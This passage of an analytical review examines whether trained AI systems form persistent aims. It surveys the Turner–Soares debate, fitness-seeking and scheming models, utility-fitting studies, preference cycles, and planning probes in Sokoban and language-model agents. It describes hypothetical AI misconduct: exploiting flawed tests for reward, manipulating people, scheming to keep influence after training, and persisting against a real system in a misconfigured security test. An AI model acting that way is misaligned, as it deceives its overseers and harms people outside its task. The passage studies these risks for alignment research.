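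- An AI might want to finish its task and also want to act with integrity. If it cares more about integrity, it won't deceive or fight people to get the task done.
- The AI's want might have an internal structure that doesn't make betraying people seem attractive in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes thinks that supervising how an AI works, instead of only its results, could achieve this in principle, but is sceptical about doing it in practice.
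- Companies could decide not to build AIs that pursue distant goals on their own, and keep people involved in the decisions.

Companies already sell agents that do long tasks with little supervision, so the third outcome looks unlikely. The hope about integrity is more realistic, because developers can train an agent to respond differently to different kinds of obstacles. For example, they can reward a coding agent for replacing a missing software library and penalize it for working around a denied permission. An agent trained this way could be very persistent and still stop when someone tells it to. But developers would have to check that it also stops in situations unlike those in training.

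Byrnes considers an AI's integrity and the internal structure of its wants. In both cases, he starts with an AI that persistently pursues an outcome and explains why this might not be dangerous, so neither supports the optimistic inference.

### Selecting for reward and whatever accompanies it

If an AI has aims that didn't come from its prompt, they probably came from training. Reward is the obvious candidate for such an aim, since training favours policies that get a lot of it. Turner denies that policies will aim at reward by default and has two answers to this argument from selection.

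Selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose policies get a reward of 1 if and only if they reach the goal square in a maze, and the goal square is the only red thing there. One policy aims at reward, another at the goal square and a third at red things. If each reaches the square in all of 1,000 episodes, they all score 1,000, so selection doesn't favor the policy that aims at reward.

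This changes when the targets no longer coincide. If developers put a red decoy in front of the goal in 10 of the episodes, the policy that aims at red things will score only 990. Suppose also that in another 20 episodes the goal square is out of reach, but a bug in the scoring program gives a reward for hitting a wall. The policy that aims at the goal will miss those 20 rewards, while the one that aims at reward can get them if it knows about the bug. So Turner's answer works best if the scoring is accurate, because mistakes can favour policies that aim at reward.

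Turner's other answer is a counterexample. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully they and their relatives passed on shared genes, but people don't generally try to maximize this. So we can't infer that a system aims at something just because a process selected it for that thing, although selection might sometimes produce systems that aim at what it selects for.

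Soares uses the same example to support his view. Aliens who watched early humans might have concluded that they were trying to maximize their genetic fitness. People later invented birth control, which showed that they wanted other things that had correlated with fitness in the past, such as good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. Yet people pursue these things persistently. If they hunt one kind of prey to extinction, they find something else to eat. Soares similarly expects trained AIs to pursue a messy mix of things that correlated with success in training, and probably not exactly what their developers intended.

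In his essay, Turner similarly predicts that before a policy could come to care mainly about reward, it would already be pursuing something that had accompanied reward in the past. So both deny that reward is the target and think that training can leave a policy with other aims, but they disagree about how unified and persistent those aims will be.

Soares expects AIs that succeed at long tasks to become good at overcoming obstacles in general. In reply, Turner predicted that AIs would be able to do things like write books with foreshadowing without aims that carry over between situations. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AIs could write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. He gave an 85% chance that, if this happened, AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it.

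Another commenter replied that the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody knew how to measure it. Turner suggested asking a sample of AI researchers how much a system seemed to want things. This would be better than nothing, but researchers might disagree for the same reasons Turner and Soares do. Without an agreed test, even a very good novel written by an AI wouldn't show which of them was right.

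The evolution example supports Soares's argument more than the optimistic inference. It shows that selection can produce persistent aims even if they differ from what the process selects for. But evolution also produced moss and barnacles, which don't find new ways to pursue goals. To predict what training will produce, we need to know when selection favours general aims over narrower ones.

### General aims and collections of narrow ones

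*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats an AI as a combination of computations that gain influence by leading to reward. It concludes that an aim will tend to gain influence if pursuing it earns reward as a side effect.

Even when an aim correlates with reward, whether training strengthens it can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose a coding agent wants a high number to appear in the log file that records its rewards. If its only way to raise that number is to write code that passes the tests, pursuing the aim will also earn it more reward, and training will strengthen the aim. If the agent can edit the log file directly without changing the reward that training uses, the edit earns it no reward, so it doesn't lead training to strengthen the aim.

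Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motives that could all earn as much reward as possible.

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something else that closely determines how much influence they will have after training.
- *Schemers* want that influence because it will help them to achieve something else, such as making a lot of paperclips in the distant future.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as passing the tests in coding tasks and flattering the user in conversations.

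Ideal versions of all three would behave in the same way during training. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) explains why the difference matters after training. If an agent exploits a flaw in its tests because it wants reward, a more capable version would have a reason to look for entirely new ways of getting reward, including manipulating people. If the same behaviour came from a kludge fitted to the training tasks, the agent would be unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently. People who accept the optimistic inference are in effect predicting that training will produce kludges whose parts don't add up to much of an aim.

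Varied training makes kludges less likely, for much the same reason as in the toy model in *Physics of RL*. If none of an AI's narrow motives suits a new kind of task, training strengthens whatever general motive leads it to work out what would score well.

But the variety has to be in what earns reward, not just in the tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris think developers may use so few kinds of scoring that one narrow motive for each is enough. An agent could train on 100,000 different programming problems and need only the motive to pass the tests, even though the variety of problems would require it to know a lot about how software works. So training can push a policy strongly towards a world model and only weakly towards a single aim that covers everything it does.

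One general aim may take fewer of a network's weights to represent than many narrow ones, but narrow habits are quicker to use because they skip some of the reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect pretraining to have lasting influence, because reinforcement learning doesn't continue until behaviour is perfect. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

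Even a kludge may have persistent aims. An agent motivated to pass a set of tests might spend hours getting around broken tools and misleading error messages. In Soares's sense it wants the tests to pass, although it may lose all interest in them once the task ends. Success at long tasks is good evidence for this kind of persistence, but much weaker evidence for an aim that continues from one task to the next, which an AI would need to deceive its trainers for some long-term end. The difference will matter less as tasks get longer, because an agent that can run a six-month project on its own may need an aim that lasts six months.

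An AI's aims could also change after training. Mallen points out that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from what evolution selected in their ancestors. He expects something similar to happen with AIs once they have better memories, communicate more with each other and have more control over their own learning. He also thinks the most important thing his model leaves out is how an AI's reflection on its own motives affects them, which might matter more than anything that happened in training.

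## What has been measured in trained systems

Nobody has proved that training removes preference cycles, so researchers have looked for them in language models. They have also searched inside a few trained networks for maps, plans and goals.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Early attempts to measure what language models value used questionnaires written for people. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the results shifted with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues instead asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and usually asked each question ten times, with the two outcomes in both orders.

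They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one question to the next around a mean $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the kayak has a mean of 0 and the fall in poverty has a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time. The fitted numbers then have to predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

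The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, and cycles were rarer. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1% of them. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which one painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

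This is evidence for as-if maximization because the outcomes were fixed in advance and the utilities predicted new choices, whereas Shah's method fits a utility function to whatever a system has already done. However, the choices were one-letter answers to hypothetical questions.

Critics pointed out that in close cases many models pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues replied that this is how a model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to abstain. As evidence, they showed that utilities predict choices better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would also help if picking "A" were just a bias, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Testing for that would require improving one option slightly and asking again, as with the piano and the extra $10.

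Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple predictors, to recover the fitted utility of an outcome from a network's internal activity. The probes did better on larger models. The internal activity therefore contains information about the fitted utility, and this information may be part of a goal representation, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses it to choose.

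### Cycles in newer models

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test similar to the piano test on newer models. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one.

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when the versions were compared with the other statements, the win rate rose or stayed level through all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. This rate was 41% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 59% with it, and 76% and 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. Larger models didn't consistently do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher rate than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the rate for all three sizes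 of GPT-5.4 but lowered it for GLM-4.5.

A single small dip makes a whole series fail this test, although most series rose overall. A series that never changes passes, even if the model is ignoring the improvements. Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat on average, which may partly explain its high score. An agent with a preferential gap would also produce a flat series.

The result is compatible with the very low rate of preference cycles in the 2025 study, because three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot, whereas neighbouring versions of one outcome are nearly equal. Models seem to rank outcomes fairly consistently when the differences are large, but inconsistently when they are small.

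Models are less consistent when the choices are harder. Wasson, Song and colleagues (*Do large language models rank moral values?*, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as physical harm and disloyalty. Each model answered 12 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven kinds matched the model's more frequent choice in every pair. Random answers would achieve this in about one set in 400. Only 8 sets had a ranking that predicted at least 90% of the choices in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

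Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fitted, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of them, this averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

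The 2025 study also averaged over orders, which may account for some of the coherence it found. But averaging can reveal a weak preference that noise hides in each set. Wasson and colleagues also read each answer from the model's first word, so they measured judgements made before any reasoning.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether contradictions in a model's preferences are only noise around one ranking. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and equally noisy judgements of every item, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open-weight models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

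This doesn't quite refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model allows judgements of some outcomes to be noisier than others. If judgements of A are much noisier than those of B and C, A may beat C only about 73% of the time even though there is still one ranking. But some of the contradictions were cycles, which no such model allows. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

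Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles a company board whose members each rank the options consistently but whose majority votes form a cycle. A mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the best fit used the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B. However, the best fit for OLMo 3 7B also used almost five when the model compared the populations of US cities. Those comparisons are factual, so the extra rankings may sometimes reflect uncertain knowledge rather than conflicting values.

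Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that such contradictions are unavoidable in any system that predicts the next word. If a model assigns each of two rival candidates a 40% chance of winning and always gives the likelier answer, it will say "no" when asked whether the first will win, "no" for the second, and "yes" when asked whether either will. Goldstein derives preference cycles in a similar way, though the argument may not apply within a single conversation. It also assumes that the model stays uncertain about which option is preferable. Training could remove that uncertainty by making the model put nearly all its probability on one answer, so the argument doesn't set a firm limit.

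### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A utility function that predicts a model's survey answers might not influence anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the 2025 method and again found coherent choices, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

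Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. A panel of other models judged the two entries without knowing which version each came from. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in three other ways, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

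| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when told to, but didn't do so to bring about outcomes they had said they preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change this.

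The experiment resembles the one in which rats came to dislike the food they had been working for. Rats that pressed the lever less must have been taking the food's value into account. These models kept working equally well when the value of the outcome changed, which suggests that the fitted utilities are not goals that drive their work. As with the rats, failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a model may not believe in the sponsor, or may think its job is to write a decent essay whatever the prize. The models may also have other goals that a survey about nationalities, religions, animals and policies wouldn't detect.

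### Whether errors have a direction

If a capable system fails because it is pursuing the wrong outcome, it should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

One study defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, the part that changes from run to run, rather than from bias, the part that repeats. It tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on tasks that included science questions and repairs to real software.

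Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, the success rates were similar but the longer attempts were much more incoherent, so the difficulty of long tasks doesn't fully explain the rise. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

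Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This would fit the optimistic inference, but their measure of incoherence can give a high score to an agent that reliably pursues the right result and occasionally slips. For the software tasks, they score whether the agent's code passes each test. If it passes a test with probability $p$, the average error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the average error, is $p$. An agent that fails the test once in ten runs therefore scores 0.9, while one that always fails it scores 0.

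The tasks also had clear and correct targets. Hägele and colleagues point out that if developers reward the wrong thing, repeated errors, such as specification gaming, could come to dominate as models improve. Their results count against treating current models as flawless maximizers on long tasks, but they don't show whether the models have persistent aims.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Apart from the probes for fitted utilities, all the evidence so far concerns behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game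 or a search procedure.

Researchers guessed that if a network playing a box-pushing game planned, it would track two facts about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained a probe to read each fact from the network's activity at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the readings looked like routes from boxes to targets.

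The routes also changed as a planner's would. The network extended them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. The planned routes improved when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, a pause that would not help a lookup table with fixed entries. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as probes began to read its plans well.

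To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the player and 200 for one of the boxes. The network normally takes the short route. They then altered its activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted the change as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in directions taken from untrained probes.

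| Layer of the network | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for untrained probes varied widely, but the difference is large, especially in the third layer. This is the strongest evidence described here for a world model in the demanding sense, meaning one that a policy uses to choose its actions. It goes beyond the 2025 theorem, which excludes games with irreversible moves, and beyond the 20-state experiment, in which the agents had explicit models from the start.

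The result is a counterexample to the optimistic inference's claim that reward leaves behind only responses tied to situations. This network was trained with reward alone, and it learned to work out a route. It also formed new plans when walls appeared or disappeared in the middle of a level, much like the cleaning robot with a map.

But the experiment changed the network's route without changing its goal. In every successful case, the boxes still ended up on the targets. To find a goal representation, someone would have to find the activity that represents targets as worth reaching, change it, and see whether the network started pushing boxes somewhere else. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans also comes mainly from individual examples. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning with another type of network and with a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether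 a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A map and a goal inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question about the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

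Arghal and colleagues found that the model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid or swapped its start and goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its few wasted moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. The model's main goal therefore came from the prompt, but something from training also drew it towards the key.

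A probe trained to draw the model's map of the grid from its internal activity identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually located the model's own position and the goal to within about two squares, but was much less precise about walls.

The decoded map can be used to check whether a wrong move fits the grid as the model seemed to represent it. A robot that goes the wrong way because it has the can's location wrong may still be trying to reach the can. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available according to the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one.

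The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87%) better than the decoded one, so the probe probably missed some of the model's information about the grid.

Another decoder, used to predict the model's next moves, got the first move right 66% of the time just after the model had finished reasoning. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore carries some information about where it will go, but the decoder could reliably recover only short plans.

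These results support a rough world model, but the evidence for a goal representation is weaker. The probe recovers the goal square's location, but it recovers the walls' locations in the same way, so this doesn't show that the model represents the square as something to reach. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by altering its internal activity in every layer at once, and only at certain words. Altering a single layer where the probes worked had no effect. They accept that they haven't established a causal link between the maps and the moves, whereas Bush and colleagues did establish one for plans in Sokoban.

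### Persistence on long tasks

AI agents now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or longer. To do so, they have to recover from failed tests, missing files and their own mistakes, then return to the original task. So persistence in Soares's sense has come with longer tasks, at least in software. This is evidence of robust success, but it doesn't show whether the goal exists anywhere outside the prompt or whether any of it remains after the task ends.

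An agent could also persist when it should stop. Suppose developers tell an agent it is attacking a simulated system in a security test, but a faulty set-up has connected it to a real one. The agent sees signs that the system is real but continues its task, without trying to hide this.

The situation differs in an important way from the one the developers described, which would seem to count against the optimistic inference. But if the agent didn't believe the signs, little had changed from its point of view. The test also supplied its target, so such a case would show that an aim supplied by a prompt can be persistent enough to cause harm, but not whether the agent had any aims of its own.

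A model's written reasoning during training could be better evidence on that question. If a model reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect later models, and tries to protect goals it thinks its developers want, the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

This would be an aim that extends well beyond the current task, which the optimistic inference rules out. But a written argument doesn't always determine what a model does. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help test whether it does in this case. Researchers could convince one copy of the model that its actions will shape its successors and another copy that they won't, then compare what the two copies do.
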